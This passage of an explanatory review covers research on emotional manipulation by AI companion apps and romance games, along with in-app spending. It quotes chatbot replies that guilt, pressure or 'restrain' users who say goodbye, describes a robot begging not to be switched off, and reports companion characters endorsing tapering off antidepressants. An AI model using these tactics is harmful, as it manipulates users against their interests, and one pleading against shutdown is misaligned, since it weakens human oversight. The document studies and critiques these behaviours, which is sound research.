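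Annotators disagreed on 12% of the dark patterns in the "other" category, twice the average rate. They often agreed that a feature encouraged spending or use but not on whether it went far enough to count as manipulation. Different studies also use different lists, which makes their totals hard to compare. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) offers a possible common list. According to a summary published by the Social Science Research Council, the paper reviews hundreds of dark patterns from earlier research and arrives at 37 that could apply to chatbots. The list describes what inspectors might look for but does not measure how often any app uses these patterns.

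### Replies to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) said goodbye 200 times to each of six apps to measure how often characters plead, which a single message to each app cannot show. The findings on manipulative farewells that the Harvard Gazette described come from this paper.

In three collections of chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a farewell. The share rose with the number of messages and passed half in some of the longest conversations. More engaged users are therefore especially likely to say goodbye, which lets the app detect that they are about to leave.

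For the audit, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a character, and the researchers then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the reply. They used a new account or a fresh conversation each time so the app's memory of earlier chats would not affect the result. Two people read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some replies contained more than one tactic, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

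| Tactic | What the character does | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts it | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | Asks questions that press the user to answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
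| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Acts as if the user needs its permission to go | Grabs the user's arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the user's intent to exit | Carries on as if nobody had said goodbye | Continues the previous topic | 3% |

At least one tactic appeared in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, used none. The average was 37.4% without Flourish and would be about 31% with it. The abstract of an early version of the paper gives 43%, while a later version gives 37%. The early abstract also refers to "real farewells", which could give the impression that customers wrote them.

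Some of these tactics do not involve a simulated need. A character who says it has one more thing to tell the user can arouse curiosity without seeming lonely. Emotional neglect fits the definition most clearly. It accounted for 21% of the 374 manipulative replies, so by this narrow measure characters displayed a need in about 79 of the 1,000 farewells to the five apps, or 8%. The true figure is probably higher, because a character who protests that the user is leaving too soon, or grabs their arm, may also seem to need them.

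De Freitas and colleagues had predicted that Flourish would not use these tactics. It focuses on mental health, sold no premium extras at the time, and is a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. They conclude that an app's behavior depends on whether its makers aim for wellness or retention. The result shows at least that a companion app can accept 200 goodbyes in a row without using these tactics.

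However, the way a company earns money seems to be only part of the explanation. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements and sold premium extras, yet the rate for PolyBuzz was more than four times the rate for Chai. The apps also used different characters. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and some may have been clingy because their creators or fans wanted them that way. Linky, in Rauh's study, had a category for "yandere" characters, who are possessive and obsessive lovers. Differences in character are a weaker explanation for Replika's rate of 31%, because Replika presents its companion as caring and supportive.

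U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Trouble in Toyland* (2025) reports on tests of four toys with built-in chatbots. According to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), two of the toys sometimes discouraged testers from leaving when the testers said they had to go.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) examined three toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, using accounts for children aged 6 to 13. The toys remembered conversations, used the child's name and were marketed as friends or companions. The assessment also found that some toys promoted as always available limited free use to 30 hours a month. A child attached to such a toy could lose access partway through the month unless a parent paid. In a poll by the same organization, only 22% of parents wanted AI toys to serve as companions, and 56% specifically did not.

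### Intent, long-term use and effects

Common Sense Media says the toys create attachment "by design", and Blom says Nintendo deliberately created a shortage of one set of cards. Both could be right, but a companion's plea could look the same on screen whichever of the causes listed by Knox and colleagues produced it. To identify the cause, investigators would need the model's instructions, its training records or the company's internal discussions.

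Minh Luong, who developed the companion app OpenCharacter, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that "all the incentives are there" to design apps so that people spend more time on them. His statement supports the economic argument, but it does not show that a particular company wrote a particular plea to make money.

The inspections were also short. De Freitas and colleagues said goodbye after four exchanges, and Rauh and colleagues never left an app unused for much more than a day. After several months, a user has a history with the character and may have confided a great deal in it, so the character's appeals could become more personal. They could also become rarer, or the user could learn to ignore them.

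Longer tests suggest that a chatbot's behavior can change during a conversation. When the Consumer Federation of America (2026) tested characters on Character.AI, safeguards weakened over longer interactions, and two characters eventually supported the user in tapering off antidepressants. This problem is different from pleading, but it is a reason not to assume that the first few messages are typical. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes a way to test longer exchanges on a larger scale, in which simulated users with different personalities talk to Replika about high-risk topics and a language model labels Replika's conversational strategies and any harmful replies. The study collected 1,674 dialogues, but its method does not reproduce a relationship that lasts for months.

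An app may change before a study of it is published. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, reports that Chai has since restricted free access and now requires a subscription to chat. Character.AI has removed chat from its version for under-18s. Chai's rate of 13.5% therefore predates its current business model, and it can't show whether the change made pleas more or less common.

Inspections also cannot measure how users respond. Adults played the children's apps for Radesky's study, so the researchers did not see whether a preschooler asked a parent for money when the *Todo Math* character cried. In the farewell audit, each conversation ended with the app's reply to GPT-4o. De Freitas and colleagues ran separate experiments with people to test whether such replies keep them talking.

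## Controlled experiments on pleas, farewells and relationship-seeking chatbots

Researchers test whether a character's plea changes what people do by comparing the behavior of two similar groups, one given a character that displays a need and the other given a character that does not. Pleas from even simple virtual pets and robots can have a measurable effect.

### Virtual pets and robots

In a randomized field experiment in the United States, 39 adolescents photographed their breakfasts for a mobile phone game. Some had a virtual pet that visibly reacted either positively or negatively, and others had one that reacted only positively. The first group was twice as likely to eat breakfast as either the second group or a control group, so positive reactions alone were apparently not enough. With so few people in three groups, a handful of teenagers could have changed the result. Like the flower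 on the early Fitbit, the pet encouraged behavior that was good for its owner.

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested a more direct appeal in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*. They had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with a humanoid robot called Nao, planning a week of activities and playing a question-and-answer game. An experimenter in another room secretly chose the robot's replies. A voice over a loudspeaker then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged about half of them not to and said it was scared that it would not "brighten up again".

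Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no plea. Those who switched it off took an average of 10 seconds if they had heard the plea and 4.7 seconds if they had not.

Some people who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, worried about doing something wrong, or surprised, so compassion alone does not explain the plea's effect. Leaving the robot on also required very little of participants, whereas staying in a chat takes time.

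For ten minutes, the robot had been chatty with half of the participants, joking and talking about its preferences, and businesslike with the rest. The robot's manner made no significant difference to how many people left it on. Among those who switched it off after a plea, people who had met the businesslike robot hesitated longer, for 14 seconds rather than 6. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional outburst clashed with the impression these people had formed. People who liked the robot more also reported more stress afterwards.

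Sympathy does not always change behavior. In an earlier experiment that Horstmann and colleagues describe, every participant followed instructions to give a robot what seemed to be the strongest available electric shock, even though they showed compassion for it.

### Keeping people after a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues, whose audit found manipulative replies to 37% of goodbyes, also tested whether such replies keep people talking. In May 2025, 1,161 American adults from an online research panel chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and modeled on popular apps. A pop-up then told them their required time was over and asked them to send one of three goodbyes.

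Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages, assigned at random. The manipulative messages came from the audit and represented five of its six tactics. Participants could then press a prominent button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. They did not know they would be paid for the extra time, so they had no financial reason to stay.

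People who received the neutral farewell stayed for 16 seconds on average. When Jessie said it wanted to say "one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds. The clearest display of need, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", kept people for 42 seconds. That was the smallest effect of the five, though almost the same as the 43 seconds for a complaint that the user was leaving already.

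The widely reported increase of "up to 14 times" refers to the number of messages people sent after Jessie hinted at one more thing. They sent 3.6 on average, compared with 0.23 after the neutral farewell. People who received the plea sent 0.93 on average, so the plea added less than one message per person.

Participants then rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect is explained by a particular feeling. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained any of the effects. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain the additional messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the additional time, which is consistent with people sending a quick retort. After the plea, curiosity had an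 effect in the opposite direction, perhaps because people found Jessie's neediness off-putting.

De Freitas and colleagues doubted beforehand that guilt would matter much. People usually feel guilty toward someone they are close to, and these participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes. "I exist solely for you" would be an odd thing for a human stranger to say after so short a conversation. The same words might affect someone differently if they had talked to a character every day for a year.

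The questions about guilt covered remorse, guilt and wanting to apologize, so they could also have missed people's concern for Jessie or sense of responsibility for it. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 50 for each tactic. Among people who received the plea, 54% answered politely, 21% pushed back and 2% showed curiosity. One participant kept reassuring the character after it said it was afraid of being alone again, while another told the character it was going to stop existing and added "lol".

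Many people who kept talking were still trying to leave. In the conversations that the researchers read, about 75% of these people, across the five tactics, repeated that they were going. Some of the additional time was therefore spent on a longer goodbye, in which people were polite to the chatbot as they would be to a person.

The experiment could not separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of giving people something to answer. The neutral farewell wished them a peaceful day and closed the conversation, but a friendly question about their evening might also have kept them typing. The experiment used only one message for each tactic, so a less dramatic plea might have done better or worse.

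Participants also had to say goodbye. Most of the chatbot conversations the researchers had collected earlier contained no goodbye, so a real app would have fewer chances to make such a reply.

### Longer acquaintance and annoyed customers

To test whether conversation length mattered, De Freitas and colleagues next had 1,160 American adults chat with the companion for 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The companion then either gave a neutral farewell or hinted that it had one more thing to say. The hint was equally effective at prolonging the conversation after 5 and 15 minutes. It raised participants' curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but did not increase how much they expected to enjoy continuing.

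This result is weak evidence about simulated needs, because the researchers did not repeat the plea. They thought tactics based on guilt or obligation might be stronger in much longer or more intimate conversations.

De Freitas predicts this too in his account of caregiving-system capture. He cites the audit and the finding that the tactics prolonged conversations as direct evidence for the account. But the experiment behind that finding offers only limited support, since the plea had the smallest effect and guilt explained none of it. None of these experiments tested the plea on people who were already strongly attached to the character.

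In the last experiment in the series, De Freitas and colleagues examined how the tactics might harm a company. They showed 1,137 adults a short exchange from a fictional app, Companiona, in which a user said goodbye and received either one of the same manipulative replies or a neutral one. Participants rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to criticize it to others. The table shows these ratings alongside the results for Jessie. The two experiments used different participants and slightly different neutral replies.

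| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) | Intention to criticize it (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 | 35 |
| Hint at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressing the user to answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 | 52 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 48 | 39 |
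| Plea that it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 | 62 |

The plea kept people for the least time and annoyed them almost as much as the character that grabbed the user's arm. Participants were also more inclined to say the company deserved to be sued, rating this 31 out of 100 after the plea and 17 after the neutral reply. The hint kept people longest and did not significantly increase any of these risks. A company that relied on these results would use hints instead of pleas.

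Yet pleas of this kind were more common than hints in the audit. This may be because pleas work better on devoted users than on research participants, or because nobody chose the pleas for their effectiveness.

The ratings of the imaginary app are also limited, because people were judging someone else's conversation with an app they had never used, and they reported intentions rather than canceling anything. A reply that looks clingy to an outsider could seem touching to a user who is fond of the character. Some participants in the experiment with Jessie did find it clingy themselves, and one posted a screenshot on Reddit that started a discussion comparing the character to possessive former partners.

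### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model

The longest of these experiments changed a chatbot's whole manner instead of a single reply. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials with a total of 3,534 British adults. The trials studied relationship-seeking models, which act to build a bond with the user, for example by claiming feelings, disclosing things about themselves or showing investment in the user.

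The researchers wanted to vary this behavior like the dose of a drug. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and processes them in a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer to shift the model's behavior. To make one, Kirk and colleagues generated about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with a relationship-seeking version and a relationship-avoiding version. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the first version more likely and the second less likely, while subtracting it did the reverse. In symbols, with *v* for the vector and λ for the dose:

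new activations = original activations + λ × *v*

At λ = 0, Llama 3.1 70B behaved as usual. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = +1 it was very warm and social. Written instructions can produce similar personalities, but users can change them more easily. When simulated users asked for a different style partway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

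In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five doses, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without a memory of earlier conversations. About nine in ten of those who started finished the trial. In the second trial, 1,506 people had one session with the model and, about a month later, answered further questions.

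### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes between liking something, the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, the drive to seek it out or continue. The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep wanting to play long after the games have stopped being fun. A company can earn money from either, but it is more worrying when customers want a product more while liking it less.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each session how likeable and engaging the model was. In the first session, people rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of the change came from falling ratings for the relationship-seeking models, and the rest from rising ratings for the relationship-avoiding ones. People did not find the relationship-seeking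 models more helpful at any stage.

The main measure of wanting was separation distress, a weekly rating of how sad people were that their conversations with the AI had finished. Ratings averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models and rose over the month, while those models' advantage in engagement shrank. People also felt that these models understood them better, but this feeling faded over time, and somewhat faster at higher doses.

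The rise in sadness should be interpreted with some caution. It averaged almost 2 points a week across all the models, including the cold ones, and came mainly from the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. Relationship-seeking added about 0.6 points a week for each full step in λ. From the first weekly survey to the fourth, that adds up to a difference of less than 2 points between the unsteered model and the warmest one. The more reliable finding is that people who talked to warm models were sadder when the conversations ended.

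Such sadness is also only one marker of attachment. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that the bonds can be personally meaningful, but that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction.

Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person's ratings changed. Liking and wanting both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the model more but wanted it less. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependence may be forming. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. The figure was one in 11 when people who discussed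 emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model were compared with people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one. The first of these conditions is closest to how people use companion apps. The pattern includes people whose ratings moved only slightly, so it does not amount to a diagnosis of addiction.

Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at a moderate dose, λ = 0.5, and were lower at λ = 1. The researchers suggest that a machine may put people off by showing too much emotion or claiming to have lived a human life. This fits the poor results of Jessie's plea. Moderate warmth may therefore be more profitable than begging, and it is harder for critics to object to. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at λ = 0.28.

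At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. 44% said goodbye, although it took time and earned them nothing. The odds of doing so were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. Relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models did not differ significantly overall, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model. Of the people who said goodbye to that model, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other models.

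After four weeks, relationship-seeking had made no measurable difference to emotional health (anxiety, depression and wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The warm models improved people's mood right after a conversation, but the effect weakened over the month. People who had discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics. But they did no worse than people who had talked to the model only once, so the conversations may have been a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm.

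These trials compared warm AI with cold AI and did not randomly assign anyone to use no AI. The warm models combined humor, displays of emotion, self-disclosure and interest in the user, so the results cannot show what a simulated need does by itself. Because the researchers fixed the length and number of sessions and paid people to attend, they could measure whether participants wanted more of the AI, but not whether participants would have used it more if free to choose.

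### Loneliness and contact with other people

Other experiments tested whether chatbots help lonely people at all. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), another paper led by De Freitas, reports that talking to a companion relieves loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than keeping a journal. In the week-long study, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day.

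The trial that compared a chatbot with a human peer had a less favorable result. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which a team led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia divided nearly 300 first-semester students into three groups. One group texted a fellow student, one chatted daily with a supportive chatbot, and one wrote a sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person were less lonely at the end. Both findings can be true, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without making someone less lonely two weeks later. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot in Li's trial could remember earlier conversations.

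He also describes a 21-day trial by Guingrich and Graziano, who assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion or play word games every day. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which is evidence against assuming that every companion is addictive.

A six-week trial that De Freitas co-authored had more encouraging results. College students who received a wellness-oriented companion app reported better wellbeing and felt more connected to their university than students who did not. The comparison group had no substitute activity, so part of the benefit could have come from having any regular wellbeing activity. The result still suggests that a companion can support a user's other relationships.

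The newest of these trials, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), studied ordinary chatbot use. It randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Compared with the one-day group, those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socializing. They were still less lonely two weeks after they resumed using AI.

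Of these people, 84% used AI mainly for productivity, not company. While they went without it, they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to a chatbot. AI can therefore reduce human contact even when its users aren't attached to it and it displays no needs. If users of a companion app see less of their friends, attachment to the character is only one possible explanation.

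### What the experiments leave open about spending

None of the experiments on pleas or relationship-seeking models recorded whether people bought anything from the character or its maker. Jessie had nothing to sell, and Companiona did not exist. Kirk and colleagues came closest in a preliminary study that asked 297 people how much they would pay, from £0 to £30, for a month's access to the model. The question was hypothetical, and people may name a price they would not actually pay.

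Each week in Kirk and colleagues' main trial, participants also discussed with the AI whether to give part of a real £5 bonus to charity, and in another task they discussed whether to continue with the study. The researchers plan to publish these results separately. The results could show whether a relationship-seeking model is better at persuading people to give away money or come back, although giving to charity is different from paying a company for more time with a character.

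The experiments so far support the claim that displays of need can change behavior, but whether this raises revenue depends on how a company makes money. The plea kept people in the conversation for about 26 seconds longer than a neutral farewell. Ark Invest thought advertising could bring in about $0.15 an hour, and at that rate the extra time is worth about a tenth of a cent. Losing one $15 payment, the monthly price in the earlier example, would cancel out the advertising revenue from about 14,000 pleas.

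Pleas would be worth much more to companies if they persuaded subscribers not to cancel. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to randomly vary a character's reply when long-standing users try to cancel, then track renewals and purchases over the following months. Companies can run this experiment on their own customers, but outside researchers would need a company's cooperation.

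## Spending and revenue data

Outsiders don't have access to companies' own experiments, so they have to use purchase records, surveys and market research to estimate how much money attachment brings in. Data on games are better than data on companion apps, partly because researchers have spent years studying whether games' random draws are a form of gambling.

### The cost of a random draw

If each draw costs $2, a character with a 1% chance of appearing, as in the earlier example, costs $200 on average. But the cost varies widely between players, because the chance of still lacking the character after *n* draws is 0.99^*n*.

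| Draws | Money spent | Players who still lack the character |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $100 | 61% |
| 69 | $138 | 50% |
| 100 | $200 | 37% |
| 200 | $400 | 13% |
| 300 | $600 | 5% |

Half of players get the character for $138 or less, while one in twenty spends more than about $600. A player who has spent $200 without getting the character is no closer than at the start and can expect to spend another $200.

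Du and Wolfe (2026), in *Social communities in gacha gaming and adolescent problem gambling risk*, call guarantees against this kind of bad luck "pity systems". If the game in the example guaranteed the character on the 100th draw, nobody would pay more than $200, and the average cost would fall to about $127:

(1 − 0.99^100) / 0.01 ≈ 63 draws

The pity rule protects players from the worst luck, but it also makes it harder for those who have already spent a lot to stop. After 90 failed draws, a player is guaranteed the character within ten more, for at most $20. Without the guarantee, the expected cost from that point would still be $200.

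Some games guarantee the player a rare character, but there is an even chance that it is not the one they want. If it isn't, the next rare character is guaranteed to be. In the example, this would raise the most a player could pay to $400 and the average to about $190.

### Who pays

Most in-app spending comes from a small minority of customers. *iPhone's Digital Marketplace* (2017) examined 15 months of purchases in iPhone apps of all kinds. The top 1% of buyers, about 154,000 people, accounted for 59% of the spending, while the bottom half accounted for less than 2%. Many of these top buyers spent in bursts, and about two-thirds of them were among the top 1% in no more than half of the months.

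Game companies call their highest-spending customers "whales" and try to identify them early. *Customer Lifetime Value in Video Games Using Deep Learning and Parametric Models* (2018) tried to do this for *Age of Ishtaria*, a role-playing game with several million players. About 2% of the players provided up to half of the game's revenue. The 2% is the more informative number, because the half partly reflects the paper's definition of whales as the top spenders who together made up 50% of a month's revenue.

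Neither dataset shows whether the big spenders could afford what they spent. For *Heavy spenders in digital games* (2026), Meschik, Hammer and colleagues asked 2,308 Austrian students aged 10 to 19 about their spending, gaming habits and family finances. Meschik, who also counsels families affected by problematic gaming, began the study after meeting many young players who spent large sums.

*Free-to-play video games carry heavy financial costs for a vulnerable minority* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 818 of the students had bought something in a game in the past year, spending about €170 each on average. The top 10% of these buyers, 85 students, accounted for 61.4% of the spending. They averaged just over €1,000 each, which leaves about €73 each for the other buyers. Teenagers from poorer families spent about as much as those from richer ones, so the purchases probably took a larger share of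 the poorer teenagers' money.

Of the heavy spenders, 14.1% (about 12 people) met the criteria for gaming disorder, a loss of control over gaming that disrupts daily life, compared with 4.2% (about 31 people) of the other buyers. A spending limit aimed only at heavy spenders would therefore miss most of the buyers in this sample who met the criteria. The spending amounts are rough because the students had to remember a year of small purchases.

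### Random draws and problem gambling

Most research on gambling and random draws concerns loot boxes, which are virtual containers of random items. They are more common than gacha in Western computer and console games. *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* found that people with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. A replication with 1,172 gamers, *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, found that problem gamblers had spent an average of $38 on them in the past month, compared with $11 for people without gambling problems.

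The effect sizes (η²) in the two studies were 0.054 and 0.051, so differences in gambling problems accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in loot box spending. Almost 18% of participants in the replication were problem gamblers, a far higher share than in the general population, so the sample was not typical of people who play games.

Other gambling by loot box buyers does not fully explain the link between loot boxes and problem gambling. In *Loot Boxes, Gambling, and Problem Gambling Among Young People*, the odds of problem gambling were 4.4 times as high among buyers as among others after the researchers adjusted for other gambling, impulsivity and economic circumstances. *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing* found that players who paid for loot boxes had more gambling symptoms than those who did not, but almost the same average wellbeing score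 (46.1 and 45.8).

*Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* gives three possible explanations for a correlation between loot boxes and gambling problems: buying loot boxes may cause gambling problems, loot boxes may attract people who already have such problems, or problem gamblers may spend more on everything in games. The study tested the last explanation by comparing players' spending before and after *Heroes of the Storm* removed its loot boxes. Problem gamblers spent less afterwards, which suggests that the random draws themselves had attracted some of their money. However, in some analyses the result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

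Studies that follow the same people over time can show which behavior came first. *Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder*, a review, found five such studies of adolescents, and in all five, early exposure to things like loot boxes, virtual currencies or gambling advertisements predicted later gambling problems. Among adults, only two of four studies found a similar progression. Even when loot boxes come first, they may not be the cause. Children can buy loot boxes years before they can legally enter a casino, so an impulsive child would probably encounter loot boxes before casino gambling even if one didn't lead to the other.

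Gacha players may also differ from people who buy loot boxes. Du and Wolfe surveyed 265 adolescent gacha players recruited through Reddit and found no significant relationship between spending and problem gambling. Few of these players had gambling problems, so the study could easily have missed a link. In 20 follow-up interviews, some players described pressure to keep up with others, but 13 said that fellow players discouraged spending or that they took pride in playing for free. Du and Wolfe suggest that some adolescents spend on gacha mainly as fans. These players may be attracted more by the character than by the thrill of the draw.

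### The revenue of *Love and Deepspace*

*Love and Deepspace* sells its romantic scenes through random draws, which links attachment to chance more directly than most games do. PocketGamer.biz's *Love and Deepspace celebrates second anniversary as $1bn milestone draws near* (2026) reports an estimate that players spent $933.7 million in the game's first two years, $410 million in the first and $522.6 million in the second. Americans accounted for 7% of downloads but 13% of spending. mobilegamer.biz's *Data digest* later reported that total spending had passed $1 billion.

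Both outlets rely on AppMagic, which sells market data to game companies and benefits from publicity about lucrative games. Its figures are estimates rather than company accounts, and they may well be too low in this case. GamingonPhone's *Love and Deepspace generates nearly a billion in global revenue* repeats the newspaper Shanghai Daily's figure of more than $826 million for roughly the first 15 months. AppMagic counts only purchases through Apple's and Google's app stores, and Google's store does not operate in China, where Android users download games from other stores.

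Revenue from *Love and Deepspace* rises sharply when the game offers new scenes with its characters for a limited time. This Is Game SEA's *Love and Deepspace Tops Gacha Revenue in December 2025* cites estimates by the market data firm Sensor Tower of about $30 million for November and $82 million for December. The Throne of Eros event, which featured several of the love interests, brought in more than $22 million, according to AppMagic.

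Mobidictum's *Inside the monetization strategy of Love and Deepspace* summarizes a report in which AppMagic also names emotional attachment as a major reason players keep spending. But sales data cannot establish this. A player might pay during an event because she loves the character, because she dislikes missing out, or because a new story is worth the money to her. Researchers have used surveys to try to separate these motives.

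### Attachment and spending in romance games

*Exploring Emotional Investment* (Limanseto, 2025), a master's thesis focused on *Love and Deepspace*, surveyed 437 Chinese and international players of otome games. Players with stronger one-sided bonds with the characters tended to spend more, but this link weakened when the analysis also included emotional engagement and fear of missing out. Fear of missing out aroused by limited-time events was the strongest predictor of spending.

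Enjoyment did not significantly predict spending in the same analysis. Players may still need to enjoy the game before they will pay for it. If most of them enjoy it about equally, enjoyment would not explain why some pay more than others.

The story of *Mystic Messenger*, a 2016 romance game, takes place in real time over eleven days, in chat rooms that open every two or three hours. Players have to keep to the game's schedule, as Tamagotchi owners do, but they can buy a missed chat with in-app currency.

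*Yearning for Love* (Buhleier, Engelstätter and Tafreschi, 2025) reports a survey of 402 women who played the game, recruited from fan communities. About 70% had spent money on it. How strongly a woman loved her favorite character had almost no correlation with whether she had ever paid (r = 0.064, not statistically significant).

Women who had spent $150 or more, however, scored 0.6 to 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale of love for the character than women who had spent between $5 and $150. Attachment may therefore do little to turn players into customers but help explain which customers spend heavily. This comparison rests on few people, since only 12% of the respondents had spent more than $100. Players in fan communities also tend to be fond of the characters already. The average love score was above 5 out of 7, so there were few indifferent players for comparison.

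Women who felt less romantically lonely were slightly more likely to have paid (r = −0.133). Buhleier and colleagues suggest that players with partners may pay to save time, so that the game takes less attention away from the relationship. But among women who had paid, those who had spent $50 to $150 were lonelier than those who had spent less than $5.

Two larger surveys of Chinese players found a clearer connection, but they measured intentions to buy rather than purchases. In *Finding love in online games*, Gong and Huang (2023) found that among 615 women, those with stronger romantic feelings for characters had stronger intentions to buy. They suggested that strengthening these feelings might increase game revenue, according to PsyPost's *Social anxiety makes young women more prone to establishing in-game romantic relationships*. *Getting hooked on mobile games*, a survey of 2,045 gacha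 players, found that people intended to buy more if they were satisfied with a game, committed to it and had already invested a lot in it. Bonds with characters strengthened that commitment, particularly in romance games.

Spending could also increase attachment. Players who buy more cards see more intimate scenes and get to know the character better, which may make them feel closer to him. None of these surveys followed players over time, so they cannot separate this effect from the effect of attachment on spending.

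Merchandise usually has a fixed price and no random draw, so spending on it can also help separate the effect of attachment from that of chance. Most of the 22 players interviewed for *Buying Game Derivative Products Is Different from In-Game Purchases* said they bought things both inside and outside games because they were attached to characters. One had spent more than 3,000 yuan in a game on favorite characters and about 5,000 yuan on products such as a model kit, a poster and a headset. The thrill of a draw cannot explain the 5,000 yuan. Most of the others spent more inside the game, where chance and attachment are harder to tell apart.

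### Companion apps

Companion apps earn much less than the most successful romance game, *Love and Deepspace*. Gadget Review's *AI Companion Apps Hit $120M as Digital Relationships Go Mainstream* (2025) reports estimates by Appfigures, which sells app store data to developers. The 337 apps then active, 128 of them launched that year, took in $82 million in the first half of 2025, and Appfigures expected more than $120 million for the whole year. That forecast looks cautious, since matching first-half revenue in the second half would have brought the total to $164 million. *Love and Deepspace* earned over $500 million in roughly the same year.

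The top 10% of AI companion apps captured 89% of revenue. If that share applied to the first half of 2025, about 34 apps earned an average of just over $2 million each, and the other 300 or so averaged about $30,000. Many small developers would struggle to pay for much safety work out of $30,000, although they also have fewer users who could be harmed.

Apps aimed at people looking for a girlfriend were the most popular. According to BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track*, 17% of active companion apps had "girlfriend" in their name, while 4% had "boyfriend" or "fantasy". The main earner among romance games, by contrast, has a largely female audience.

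Revenue per download rose from $0.52 in 2024 to $1.18 in 2025. These averages do not show what share of users pay or how much each of them spends. With the $15 monthly subscription from the earlier example, an app would earn about $1.18 per download if 8% of people who downloaded it paid for one month, or if 0.8% paid for ten months. In the second case, the business would depend on a small group of people with long relationships with their characters, and any harm from appeals to their attachment would probably be concentrated among them.

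The estimates also leave out payments on companies' own websites, which may matter most for sexual companions because app stores restrict sexual content. They describe the market in mid-2025, before Chai began to require a subscription, so they may be a poor guide to how much its users pay now.

### Companion characters in general chatbots

Some companies include companions in a general chatbot subscription. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added animated characters to its chatbot Grok, including Ani, a flirtatious anime-style young woman. Musk announced the characters as a feature for subscribers to SuperGrok, which cost $30 a month. Talking to Ani could raise a score for her affection toward the user, much like the relationship levels in Replika and Linky.

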